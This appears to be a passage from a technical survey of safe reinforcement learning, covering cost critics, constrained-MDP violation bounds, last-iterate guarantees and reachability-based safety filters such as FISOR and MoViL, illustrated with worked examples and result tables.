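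COX-Q's checks also require accurate cost critics. Each critic predicts quantiles of the distribution of future costs instead of a single average. The algorithm pools the quantiles from all the critics and discards some of the lowest to counter underestimation of cost. For reward, it discards some of the highest values.

Suppose two critics predict costs of 0, 1 and 5, and 1, 2 and 9. The mean of all six values is 3. Discarding the lowest two raises it to 4.25. The remaining values enter the bootstrapped target, so the increase, unlike CAL's margin, can accumulate from state to state. Even perfect quantiles would give an estimate above the true mean after this truncation.

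Truncating too many values can also suppress learning when costs or rewards are rare. Li and colleagues found this in navigation tasks, so they kept all the quantiles there and used a high estimate of worst-case cost to train the actor and λ. They discarded low cost values only in the velocity tasks.

### Training cost and test cost

The velocity tasks impose a speed limit on simulated walking robots, so costs are frequent and immediate. In ten runs per task, COX-Q kept the cost incurred during data collection near or below the cost limit, especially later in training, while its test cost quickly fell to almost zero. Li and colleagues give the cost limit as 5 unsafe steps per episode in one place and 25 in another, so the size of the gap between training and test costs is unclear.

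Replacing COX-Q's exploration with an ORAC-style version, while keeping the same critics, made training cost less well controlled. Both kinds of exploration increased training cost compared with using the critics alone, but COX-Q's kept the increase within the limit. This supports the exploration rule as well as the critics.

On five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, training and test costs both exceeded the limit early on, when the critics underestimated cost, but eventually fell below it. With such an underestimate, COX-Q may permit a shift because the cost appears to be within the limit. Its two controls can't compensate immediately, since one uses the underestimated prediction and the other responds only after costs occur.

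The improved exploration direction also made little difference in navigation. In the first 200,000 steps, the combined direction conflicted with either cost or reward less than 10% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation is a bigger obstacle than the exploration mechanism when costs are sparse.

### The driving test

Reward and cost conflicted more often in the driving experiment. A simulated car had to overtake on a two-lane highway, cross an intersection without traffic lights or turn at a T-junction. Colliding or leaving the road incurred a cost of 10 and ended the episode. Li and colleagues set the cost limit at 0.01, so low that the car's cost stayed above it throughout training, and switched off the adjustment based on recent costs.

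Each method trained for 512,000 steps with one random seed per scenario and then ran 2,000 test episodes. CPPO-PID is an on-policy method that uses the multiplier update of Stooke and colleagues. This version of ORAC uses the same type of critics as COX-Q. In the table, unsafe events are collisions and departures from the road during training.

| Scenario and measure | CPPO-PID | SAC-Lag | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
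|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking: unsafe events in training | 3,697 | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Overtaking: test collisions | 331 | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Overtaking: test timeouts | 0 | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection: unsafe events in training | 4,969 | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| Intersection: test collisions | 183 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction: unsafe events in training | 5,513 | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
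| T-junction: test collisions | 195 | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

Off-policy training can evidently produce a safer policy than on-policy training with the same amount of data. CPPO-PID is on-policy, so its cost estimates more closely match the policy it runs, but it collided most often in all three scenarios and had the most unsafe events during training. The benefit of reusing old data can outweigh that of a closer match, although 512,000 steps is a short run for an on-policy method, and more training might narrow the difference.

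The methods also rank differently on training safety than on test safety. CAL had fewer unsafe training events than COX-Q in every scenario but more test collisions. COX-Q is the better choice if training happens in a simulator, but CAL's safer training might matter more on a real road.

ORAC had about as many overtaking collisions as COX-Q, but its car ran out of time in 887 episodes. It collided in 8.7% of the other 1,113 episodes, compared with 5.0% for COX-Q. A low collision count may therefore mean only that the car avoided overtaking.

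None of the policies met the cost limit. In overtaking, COX-Q had 99 collisions and 4 departures from the road, for an average cost of about 0.5 per episode, or 50 times the limit. Differences such as 12 versus 18 collisions in 2,000 episodes could be due to chance, and the variation between training runs is unknown because only one training seed was used.

### Optimistic and pessimistic costs in theory

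Theoretical results on when exploration can stay within a cost limit usually assume a finite number of states and actions, so that the algorithm can count how often it has tried each action. From this count, n, the algorithm calculates an uncertainty bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Subtracting the bonus from the estimated cost encourages exploration, while adding it makes exploration safer.

Suppose the cost limit is 3, a route's true and estimated costs are both 3.5, and an optimistic algorithm subtracts a bonus of 5/√n from the estimate after n trials of the route. After 25 trials the bonus is 1, so the algorithm uses a cost of 2.5 and takes the route. If the estimate stays at 3.5, the algorithm rejects the route only after 100 trials, when the bonus has fallen to 0.5. Each of the 75 additional episodes exceeds the limit by 0.5.

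*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) introduced OptCMDP, which uses optimistic cost estimates and assumes the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. With high probability, this keeps the best safe policy among the options in every episode, but it may also admit unsafe policies. Efroni and colleagues prove that the total violation grows no faster than about √K over K episodes, so the average violation per episode approaches zero, but the agent can still break the limit many times.

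A pessimistic algorithm has the opposite problem. Suppose another route has an estimated cost of 2.5 and a bonus of 1. The pessimistic cost is 3.5, so the algorithm can't take the route every time, even though it is probably safe. It can still take it sometimes if it knows a safer baseline policy. With a baseline cost of 1, taking the new route with probability 0.8 gives a pessimistic average of exactly 3:

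0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3

The robot can then collect data, reduce the bonus and use the route more often. If the baseline cost were 2.9, the largest permitted probability would be only one sixth. The robot can therefore explore faster when the baseline's cost is further below the limit.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach in its OptPess-LP algorithm. The algorithm runs a known baseline policy until the baseline's pessimistic cost is below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. After that, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

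Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) found that OptPess-LP was so cautious in practice that it ran the baseline policy for long periods. Their algorithm, DOPE, keeps OptPess-LP's pessimistic costs and reward bonus but also chooses favourable transition probabilities, as OptCMDP does. This makes exploration easier, and the amount added to the estimated costs is large enough to keep the chosen policy safe.

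In the table, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, N the number of possible transitions, H the episode length and d_b the baseline's cost. Reward regret is the total shortfall in reward compared with the best safe policy. The bounds omit constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with K.

| Algorithm | Required in advance | Reward regret | Cost violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | A safe policy exists | H²√(SNK) | H²√(SNK) |
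| OptPess-LP | A strictly safe policy and its cost | H³√(S³AK)/(d − d_b) | 0 |
| DOPE | A strictly safe policy and its cost | H³S√(AK)/(d − d_b) | 0 |

DOPE's bound is lower than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S, which is 10 in an environment with 100 states. Both guarantees of zero violation hold with high probability for the policy that runs in each episode. But they only cover its expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the limit.

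Later work reduces some of the restrictions. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends pessimistic exploration to larger problems in which a linear function of known features describes the environment. For the simpler one-step version, it also proves that the algorithm has to run the baseline only a logarithmic number of times. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) analyses how to learn a baseline with a larger safety margin while keeping every episode's expected cost within its limit. In the example, this would be like replacing the baseline that costs 2.9 with one that costs 1.

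Some designers can accept violations in return for faster learning. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) studies problems in which the safety threshold is uncertain. With an optimistic threshold, the total violation can grow, but more slowly than the number of episodes. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) plans with a slightly looser limit when small violations are acceptable and a stricter one when they are not.

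An algorithm that must never enter an unsafe state needs stronger assumptions. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) assume that the robot knows how its actions move it, starts in a safe area and knows how quickly safety can change with distance. For example, if the safety threshold is 5 and the score can change by at most 2 per metre, everywhere within 1.5 metres of a location that scores at least 8 is safe. The robot enters a new location only if it also has a safe route in and back. In tests that included Martian terrain data, the method found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method, without a safety violation.

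### When safe and unsafe policies cancel out

A low total violation can also be misleading, depending on how the total treats safe episodes. Suppose the limit is 10 and training alternates between policies with expected costs of 0 and 20. The average is exactly 10, yet half of the policies exceed the limit by 10. The two standard measures of violation are

signed violation = Σ (J_c(π_k) − d)

strong violation = Σ max(0, J_c(π_k) − d)

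After 100 episodes, the strong violation is 500 but the signed violation is 0, because each safe policy cancels out an unsafe one. The earlier bound on the average of J_c − d for multiplier updates has the same weakness.

Efroni and colleagues prove a bound on strong violation for OptCMDP but only on signed violation for their algorithms with Lagrange multipliers. They think the difference reflects a limitation of the existing convergence theory for such updates. Liu and colleagues describe a multiplier method that needs no known safe policy and keeps total violation below a constant. That total is also signed, so the constant doesn't bound how often the robot exceeds the cost limit.

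Reward has a similar problem, because an unsafe policy can earn more reward than the best safe one and hide poor performance elsewhere. According to *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), the extra reward is at most the excess cost times the optimal multiplier. That multiplier is 0.5 at the earlier junction, so a policy that exceeds the cost limit by 1 can earn at most 0.5 extra. A bound on strong violation therefore also limits how much reward regret unsafe policies can hide.

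### Deploying the last policy

A guarantee for the average applies to a mixture of the training policies. To run the mixture, the system saves every policy and picks one at random at the start of each episode. In the alternating example, the mixture has an expected cost of 10, while the last policy has a cost of either 0 or 20, depending on when training stops.

Averaging the policies' actions doesn't reproduce the mixture. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, a random choice between them is safe, but the average of their steering angles may lead straight into the obstacle.

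Even a bound on strong violation doesn't guarantee that the last policy is safe. If the total violation after a million episodes is 1,000, up to 50 policies may have exceeded the limit by 20 each, and the last may be one of them. A last-iterate guarantee, by contrast, applies to the last policy itself.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) compares algorithms with these guarantees, including OMDPD from *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025). The table shows how fast each bound grows with the number of episodes T, ignoring constants and logarithms.

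| Algorithm | Bound on strong violation | At T = 1 million | Last-iterate guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMDPD | √T | 1,000 | No |
| RPD-OE | T^0.93 | 380,000 | Yes |
| UOpt-RPGPD | T^(6/7) | 139,000 | Yes |
| FlexDOME | Nearly constant | Nearly constant | Yes |

Zuo and colleagues' FlexDOME algorithm tightens the cost limit by a margin that shrinks as t^(−1/6). It also penalises large multipliers and rewards randomness in the policy, which reduces oscillation. After an initial period, the margin has to match or exceed the error in each episode, so safe episodes don't have to compensate for unsafe ones. Earlier methods used margins that offset the errors only in total.

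The margin shrinks so slowly that after a million episodes it is still a tenth of its original size. The bound on reward regret grows as T^(5/6) instead of √T. The nearly constant violation may also be large, because it allows for violations throughout the initial period. The bound on the length of that period grows at least as fast as H^9, where H is the number of steps per episode, and H^9 is already about two million when H is 5.

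In experiments with 20 states and five-step episodes, FlexDOME accumulated almost no constraint violation, while two competing methods oscillated and accumulated more. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ because the theoretical value was too conservative. The results therefore support the general design but do not test the margin that the proof requires.

Another approach is the augmented Lagrangian, which CAL also uses. The analysis in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) implies that the current policy's violation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of multiplier updates. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many updates.

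A designer can test several saved policies and deploy the one with the lowest measured cost, but that measurement is again below the policy's true cost on average. Suppose 20 policies all have a true cost of 27, the limit is 25 and single-episode costs have a standard deviation of 15. After 100 test episodes each, the lowest of the 20 averages will be about 24.2, so the chosen policy appears to meet the limit even though none of the 20 does. Testing the chosen policy again on fresh episodes removes the bias.

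### Switching off the randomness

Many algorithms train a stochastic policy to help the robot explore, then deploy a deterministic version that always takes the mean or most probable action. This can make the system more predictable, but it also changes the safety cost.

Suppose a robot aims to pass 1 metre from the edge of a large hazard, and random steering gives its position a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. It enters the hazard about 2.3% of the time, but would never enter it without the randomness. If the robot instead aims at the centre of a post half a metre wide, the same randomness makes it miss the post about 62% of the time, whereas the deterministic version always hits it.

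When actions are discrete, the best policy may need to be random. At the junction, the detour costs 0 and the shortcut costs 8. If the cost limit is 5, the best policy takes the shortcut with probability 5/8, for an average cost of exactly 5. A deterministic version would always take the more probable action, the shortcut, at a cost of 8. With the original limit of 3, the detour is more probable, so the deterministic version would always take it and give up some reward.

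Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, analyse training with noise and then switching it off when actions are continuous. Their algorithm, C-PG, can add the noise to each action or to the policy's parameters. They prove that this procedure leads to the best deterministic policy under certain conditions. The main condition, called gradient domination, roughly rules out training getting stuck at a policy much worse than the best one.

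The amount of noise matters because the cost limit applies to the noisy policy during training. Suppose the expected cost changes by at most L for each unit of change in the parameters. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in n parameters then changes the expected cost by at most Lσ√n. With L = 2, σ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, this bound is 2. If the limit were 25, the noisy policy's expected cost would have to be at most 23 to guarantee that the deterministic policy met the limit.

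C-PG can violate the constraint even before the noise is removed. Montenegro and colleagues bound the expected violation by 4ε + ω‖λ*‖, where ε is the optimisation error, ω a regularisation weight and ‖λ*‖ the size of the optimal multipliers. With ε = ω = 0.05 and ‖λ*‖ = 2, the bound is 0.3, so lowering the training limit by about 0.3 can compensate. They report that C-PG worked well compared with existing methods on control tasks, particularly for deterministic deployment.

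An algorithm can avoid the change in policy by training a deterministic policy from the start. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada and Ding, 2024) does this for robot navigation and fluid control. Exploration then depends on randomness in the environment, which Montenegro and colleagues point out may not be enough. They also point out that the sample-based version needs a number of samples proportional to ε⁻¹⁸, so halving the error ε would multiply that number by about 262,000.

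Test episodes without noise measure the deterministic policy's cost directly, but the Lagrange multiplier λ usually depends on the noisy training episodes. Suppose the training policy exactly meets a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. If noise causes 5 of those steps, removing it reduces the cost to 20 and leaves part of the limit unused. If noise instead helps the robot avoid a hazard, the deployed policy can exceed the limit.

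## Best-case safety values and when they can be trusted

A limit on expected cost allows some harm, which may be acceptable for a robot that occasionally clips a hazard but not for a car that must never hit a wall. For tasks where failure is never acceptable, researchers borrow reachability analysis from control theory, which defines safety as never entering a failure state. Its main quantity is usually the worst violation that would occur under the safest possible policy. This best-case value describes the deployed policy only if something makes the system take the safe action when it is needed to avoid failure.

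### The worst violation along a path

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from a function h(s) that measures how badly a state violates the safety requirement. A state is safe if h(s) ≤ 0. For a car approaching a wall, h can be minus the distance to the wall in metres. They define two values:

V_h^π(s) = the maximum of h along the path that policy π takes from s

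V_h*(s) = the minimum of V_h^π(s) over all policies

Both definitions assume a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result.

A policy's feasible set contains the states with V_h^π(s) ≤ 0, from which that policy never violates the requirement. The largest feasible set contains the states with V_h*(s) ≤ 0, from which at least one policy never violates it. Each policy's feasible set lies inside the largest one and may be much smaller.

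Each value has its own recursion, where s′ is the next state:

V_h*(s) = max{ h(s), min over actions of V_h*(s′) }

V_h^π(s) = max{ h(s), V_h^π(s′) }, with s′ reached by π's own action

V_h* satisfies the optimal safety Bellman equation, which assumes the safest action at every step, as the minimum target does for cumulative costs. Yu and colleagues call the equation for V_h^π the self-consistency condition. It uses the policy's own next action, as expected SARSA does.

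### A car that can stop but doesn't

A car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from a wall. Full braking slows it by 10 m/s every second, so it can stop in 20 m. The deployed policy waits until the wall is 15 m away before braking fully. The car hits the wall at 10 m/s and would have needed another 5 m to stop.

| Distance to the wall, still at 20 m/s | h now | Best-case value V_h* | Value of the late-braking policy V_h^π |
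|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | −30 | −10 | +5 |
| 25 m | −25 | −5 | +5 |
| 20 m | −20 | 0 | +5 |
| 15 m | −15 | +5 | +5 |

At 30 m, V_h* is −10 because immediate full braking would leave 10 m to spare. V_h^π is already +5 because the self-consistency condition propagates the value of the coming crash back to every earlier state. V_h* becomes positive only after the car passes the 20 m mark, when no policy can prevent the crash.

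The −10 therefore supports only the claim that the car can be kept safe, not that it will be. If an algorithm set its Lagrange multiplier from V_h* at the 30 m starting point, the multiplier would fall to zero no matter how late the policy braked.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested five trained policies on almost the same problem, starting from the same 15 combinations of distance and speed. The paper's own method, CCPO, stopped in time from all 15, so safety was possible from every start. PPO-Lag, P3O and CUP each failed from at least one. CPO also avoided every collision, but its driving cost was 39% above the optimum, compared with 1% for CCPO.

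CCPO estimates risk for the current policy. With a yes-or-no violation signal and a deterministic policy, the estimate is γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the policy's first violation, or 0 if there is none. For the late-braking car, the estimate would be positive at 30 m.

### Training on the policy's own value

The method that Yu and colleagues propose, RCRL, also puts the current policy's value into its constraint. It minimises

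E[ −V^π(s) + λ(s) V_h^π(s) ]

where V^π is the expected reward and the average is over starting states. The multiplier λ(s) depends on the state, so a dangerous start can have a large penalty without affecting a safe one. Outside the largest feasible set, no policy can bring V_h^π down to zero and λ(s) would grow forever, so Yu and colleagues cap it at a large value. There the policy mostly tries to make the violation smaller.

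A policy derived from the optimal safety equation alone would brake at 30 m, since that leaves the most room. Yu and colleagues point out that the safest action is necessary only on the boundary of the feasible set, so the car can coast for 10 m and earn reward. They also prove that if the starting states cover the largest feasible set, any policy that satisfies RCRL's constraint is safe from every state in that set. In principle, therefore, using the policy's own safety value doesn't restrict the agent to a smaller region.

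RCRL can also handle a cost budget if the state includes the remaining budget and h is the negative of that amount. With a budget of 25 unsafe steps, of which the robot has used 22, V_h^π ≤ 0 means the policy will use at most 3 more. This limit applies to every episode, so it is stricter than the usual limit on the average cost.

### When a filter makes the best case true

A safety filter checks each proposed action before the system executes it and replaces unsafe ones. The filter uses the action value Q_h*(s,a), which is the worst violation if the system takes action a in state s and acts as safely as possible afterwards.

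If the car makes a decision every quarter of a second, it covers 5 m between decisions. The late-braking policy proposes to coast at 30 m and again at 25 m, and the filter allows both because the car could still stop afterwards. At 20 m, coasting would leave only 15 m, so the filter applies full braking instead, and the car stops using all 20 m. The policy network is the same one that crashed, but the deployed policy includes the filter, so the best-case value correctly predicts that it is safe.

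Checking one action at a time is enough here because an approved action leads to a state with V_h* ≤ 0, where at least one action will pass the next check. Cumulative cost limits lack this property, so an exploring robot could pass every one-step cost check and still exceed its limit after many small increases.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter, which always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe, need not reduce the achievable reward. An ordinary algorithm maximises reward in an environment that includes the filter. If the resulting policy is within ε of the best reward in that environment, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy's reward.

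The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. If outcomes are random, every possible outcome of an allowed action must stay in the safe set. On Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and final reward matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training.

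The theorem covers the actions the system executes. Suppose that at 20 m the network proposes coasting with probability 0.6 and braking with probability 0.4. The filter replaces coasting with braking, so the car always brakes. A cost critic that bootstraps from the network's proposals would give a weight of 0.6 to a crash that cannot happen. Bootstrapping from the filtered actions gives the correct cost of 0.

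### What breaks the guarantee

Best-case safety values are most obviously untrustworthy when the filter is removed at deployment. During filtered training, the filter brakes at the 20 m mark whether the network proposes braking or accelerating. Both proposals earn the same reward, so training doesn't teach the network to brake. Without the filter, it may accelerate into the wall, even though its training record contains no violations.

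The fallback can also be weaker than the best-case value assumes. If worn brakes slow the car by only 9 m/s each second, it needs 22.2 m to stop. A filter that starts braking only 20 m from the wall will let the car hit it at about 6 m/s.

A fairly simple remedy is to evaluate the fallback policy b that will actually run. The filter allows an action only if V_h^b ≤ 0 at the next state, and otherwise lets b act. With the worn brakes, V_h^b reaches zero at 22.2 m, so the filter intervenes by that point and the car stops. The self-consistency condition ensures that V_h^b never rises while b is in control, so b doesn't have to be optimal. However, a weaker fallback makes the filter intervene earlier, which may reduce reward.

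Approximation error in the critic is harder to remove. If the critic's values are 3 m too low, the filter lets the car coast until 17 m, which is 3 m less than it needs. A task policy trained to maximize reward tends to use all the room the filter allows, so it will often reach the boundary, where such errors matter. A safety margin helps if it is at least as large as the error.

For small systems, engineers can calculate V_h* on a grid of states, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) put the practical limit at six variables. Larger systems need learned approximations, and Ganai et al. stress that someone must then verify that these preserve the guarantee.

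An uncertain model of the environment also shrinks the region that a filter can certify. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) allow an action only if every outcome consistent with the model keeps the system in the feasible zone. If full braking slows a car by somewhere between 8 and 10 m/s each second, the car must assume 8 and allow 25 m to stop. New data can narrow the range, but the car may collect it only inside the zone already certified. Their method alternates between improving the model and enlarging the zone until neither can change further. It had no violations on classic control tasks, but its guarantee holds only if the true outcome always lies within the model's range.

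### FAITH: a learned filter in the training loop

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, learn the critic, the fallback and the filter with neural networks. Their largest test involves a humanoid robot with 29 joints, for which searching over every possible action would be too slow. A backup actor therefore learns to propose the action with the lowest predicted harm, and the critic bootstraps from that action. A separate filter network learns to minimise

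‖a_exec − a_nom‖² + λ max(0, Q_h(s, a_exec) + δ)

Here a_nom is the action the task policy proposes, a_exec is the action the robot executes, and δ is a safety margin. The weight λ rises to a preset maximum during training. The formula favours the action closest to a_nom among those that pass the safety test, or the least harmful action if none passes.

The task policy trains on reward alone, with the filter in place. Zhang and colleagues use a theorem by Oh and colleagues to show that a perfect filter would give the best safe policy, but they state that this guarantee does not cover their learned filter.

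In one task, the robot walked near a protected region that represented a person. The filter raised the share of safe trajectories from 80.37% to 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. Every trajectory started with the robot at rest outside the region, so it could have stayed safe by standing still. The exact best-case value would therefore have predicted no violations, but the deployed controller entered the region in about two of 4,096 trajectories.

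In a harder task, a push at the start often knocked the robot towards the region. With the filter, the share of safe trajectories rose from 21.5% to 85.5%, about one percentage point higher than with the safest conventional filter. The robot stayed safe partly by falling away from the region, which the task did not count as unsafe. It earned about a third less reward than without the filter.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method on two smaller tasks:

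| Version | Car task: reward | Car task: safe episodes | Position task: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FAITH | 19.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Task policy trained without the filter | 9.0 | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| No data from running the backup actor | 18.2 | 97.7% | 83.9% |
| Maximum λ cut to a quarter | 19.0 | 95.3% | 0.01% |

Adding the filter only after training halved the reward on the car task, because the policy had not learned to work with it. Leaving out the backup actor's data reduced safety on both tasks. A critic trained on little data from the backup actor is likely to misjudge what that actor can do. The position task gave the highest reward outside the safe region, so a weak penalty made the filter almost useless. The experiments did not test the most dangerous change, training with the filter and then deploying without it.

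### FISOR: the best case within a fixed dataset

With a fixed dataset, minimising over all actions is risky, because the critic may underestimate the harm of an action that the data don't contain. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, introduce FISOR, which approximates the minimum over recorded actions only. It fits V_h(s) by minimising

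|τ − 1(u > 0)| × u², with u = Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s)

where 1(u > 0) is 1 if u is positive and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an action less harmful than the current estimate has nine times the weight of a more harmful one. The estimate therefore settles near the low end of the recorded values. Zheng and colleagues call this a reversed version of expectile regression, which normally estimates a high value.

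Suppose the car is at 25 m and now makes a decision every half second. Braking has a value of −5, and coasting, which leaves 15 m, has a value of +5. The table shows the regression's output when different shares of the recorded drivers brake.

| Records that brake | Mean value | FISOR's estimate | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −4.0 | −5 |
| 20% | 3.0 | −1.9 | −5 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 1.8 | −5 |

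If only 5% of the drivers brake, FISOR treats the state as infeasible even though the data contain a safe action. The estimate describes neither the drivers nor the safest policy exactly. Raising τ brings it closer to the minimum but makes it more sensitive to a few actions whose values are underestimated.

In feasible states, FISOR's policy imitates recorded actions with Q_h ≤ 0 and favours those with high reward. In infeasible states, it favours low-harm actions. At deployment, it samples 16 actions and executes the one with the lowest predicted harm. This safety check applies even far from the boundary, where caution can lose reward for no benefit.

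FISOR stayed within the cost limit on all 26 tasks of a standard offline benchmark. On one task, in which a car pushes a box, its cost was about 9 per episode against a limit of 10, although the formulation calls for no violations. When Zheng and colleagues removed the training for infeasible states, that cost rose to about 31. The policy evidently enters states from which the critic predicts a violation, so it needs training to limit violations there.

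A follow-up method, FOCAL, trains two harm critics and uses the higher estimate, for the same reason that other methods use the higher of two cost critics. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, report that it met the cost limit on every task they evaluated. Like FISOR, it learns from a discounted recursion:

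V_h(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V_h(s′) }

FOCAL sets h to −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones. If a violation is N steps away and no policy can prevent it, the recursion gives the state a value of −1 + 26γ^N. At γ = 0.99, this falls below zero when N exceeds 324, so a state certain to end in failure would count as feasible. The error is probably small in most tasks, because unavoidable failures are usually much closer, as with the car. But the choice of 25 matters, because if unsafe states had h = 1, the limit would be only 68 steps.

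### MoViL: nested sets and action checks

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids discounting by learning a series of yes-or-no classifications. The method, MoViL, starts with K₀, the set of states that are safe now. K₁ contains the states in K₀ from which some action leads back into K₀. In general, K_k contains the states from which the system can stay safe for at least k steps. The sets shrink towards the states from which it can stay safe forever.

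A car 15 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s reaches the wall after one second, even under full braking. With quarter-second steps, the car's state belongs to every set up to K₄, but not to K₅ or any later set.

MoViL works only from recorded actions, so it estimates the probability that the behaviour policy's next action leads safely into the previous set. It keeps a state if this probability is at least p_min, which Wang and Zhang set to 0.1. It also keeps any state followed in the data by at least k consecutive safe steps.

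The recovery theorem concerns a group of states C that the behaviour policy can stay inside. It assumes:

- deterministic transitions, a closed set of safe states, a closed and bounded set of actions, and continuous dynamics;
- a probability of at least α, in every state of C, that the behaviour policy's action is safe and leads back into C;
- probability estimates that are at most ε₊ too high or ε₋ too low at every layer;
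- a threshold that satisfies ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋.

The learned sets then keep all of C, and their limit contains only states from which the system can stay safe forever. With p_min = 0.1, errors of up to 0.05 in either direction are acceptable if α is at least 0.15.

The assumption about α is hard to satisfy near the boundary. At exactly 20 m, full braking is the only safe action. If the recorded drivers choose their braking force from a continuous range, they choose exactly full braking with probability zero, so C has to exclude the boundary. Wang and Zhang tested the method on a simulated car steering around an obstacle, with data in which some steering actions were at their limits. Such data give extreme actions a positive probability, which ordinary driving logs may not.

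In that test, MoViL labelled 0.42% of the unsafe states as safe and 0.62% of the safe states as unsafe. FISOR erred only on the side of caution, labelling none of the unsafe states as safe but 5.5% of the safe states as unsafe. MoViL's boundary was more accurate overall.

The deployed controller adds two components that the theorem doesn't cover. A policy that imitates good trajectories proposes an action, and MoViL executes it if the lower of two safety scores is at least 0.99. Otherwise, a fallback picks the action with the lowest predicted cost from the proposal and nine random variations of it. The cost critic's predictions assume that the behaviour policy will act afterwards.

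The fallback can therefore reject an action that could be kept safe. For example, the recorded drivers might crash 30% of the time after braking because they speed up again too soon, though a careful driver would never crash. Swerving might lead to an unavoidable crash 20% of the time. The cost critic would then predict 0.3 for braking and 0.2 for swerving, so the fallback would swerve. If the proposed action is to coast, the nine variations may not include full braking.

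MoViL still performed well on 17 offline tasks, eight with simulated robots and nine with simulated driving. The comparison included LSPC, which learns a restricted space of safe actions, and GSCO, which limits how far the policy can move from the data. Costs in the table are divided by the limit of 10, and rewards are normalised.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Robots: reward | Robots: cost | Driving: reward | Driving: cost |
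|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 9 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| FISOR | 16 of 17 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| GSCO | 17 of 17 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| MoViL | 17 of 17 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

MoViL had the lowest average cost of the methods compared. On the nine driving tasks, LSPC and BCQL, a method with a Lagrange multiplier, both earned more reward than MoViL, but LSPC broke the cost limit on four tasks and BCQL on all nine. On the robot tasks, Wang and Zhang also tried the imitation policy without any check. It earned more reward than the full method, but its cost came close to the limit. Using the fallback at every step gave less reward and a higher cost than the full method, so the check does more than switch to a cautious policy.

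These are strong results for a cost limit of 10, but each comes from 60 test episodes, so they don't establish that violations never happen. A policy that violates the requirement in 5% of episodes would have about a 5% chance of completing all 60 without a violation.

### When safety is a matter of probability

When outcomes are random, classifying a state as simply feasible or infeasible is often not useful. Suppose the car is 30 m from an obstacle and there is a 5% chance that the road is icy, which would double its stopping distance from 20 m to 40 m. On ice, even immediate full braking would fail. A filter that requires safety in every possible outcome would reject this state, while one that assumes a dry road would accept it.

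*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) introduces RESPO, which replaces the yes-or-no answer with φ^π(s), the probability that policy π ever reaches a violation from state s. This probability is 1 if s is unsafe; otherwise, it is the average of φ^π over the possible next states. For the car at 30 m, φ^π is 0.05 under immediate full braking and 1 under the late-braking policy.

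RESPO uses φ*, the violation probability of a safest policy, to weight reward against safety in each state. At φ* = 0.05, reward has a weight of 0.95 and cost a weight of 0.05. The cost is the current policy's expected cost. It seems right to use φ* only for the weights, since it describes what is possible from a state rather than what will happen under the current policy.

RESPO's safest policy is the one with the lowest expected total cost, which may not have the lowest probability of a violation. If one route has a certain cost of 1 and another has a 5% chance of a cost of 100, the safest policy takes the first route. φ* is then 1, although the second route would avoid any violation 95% of the time.

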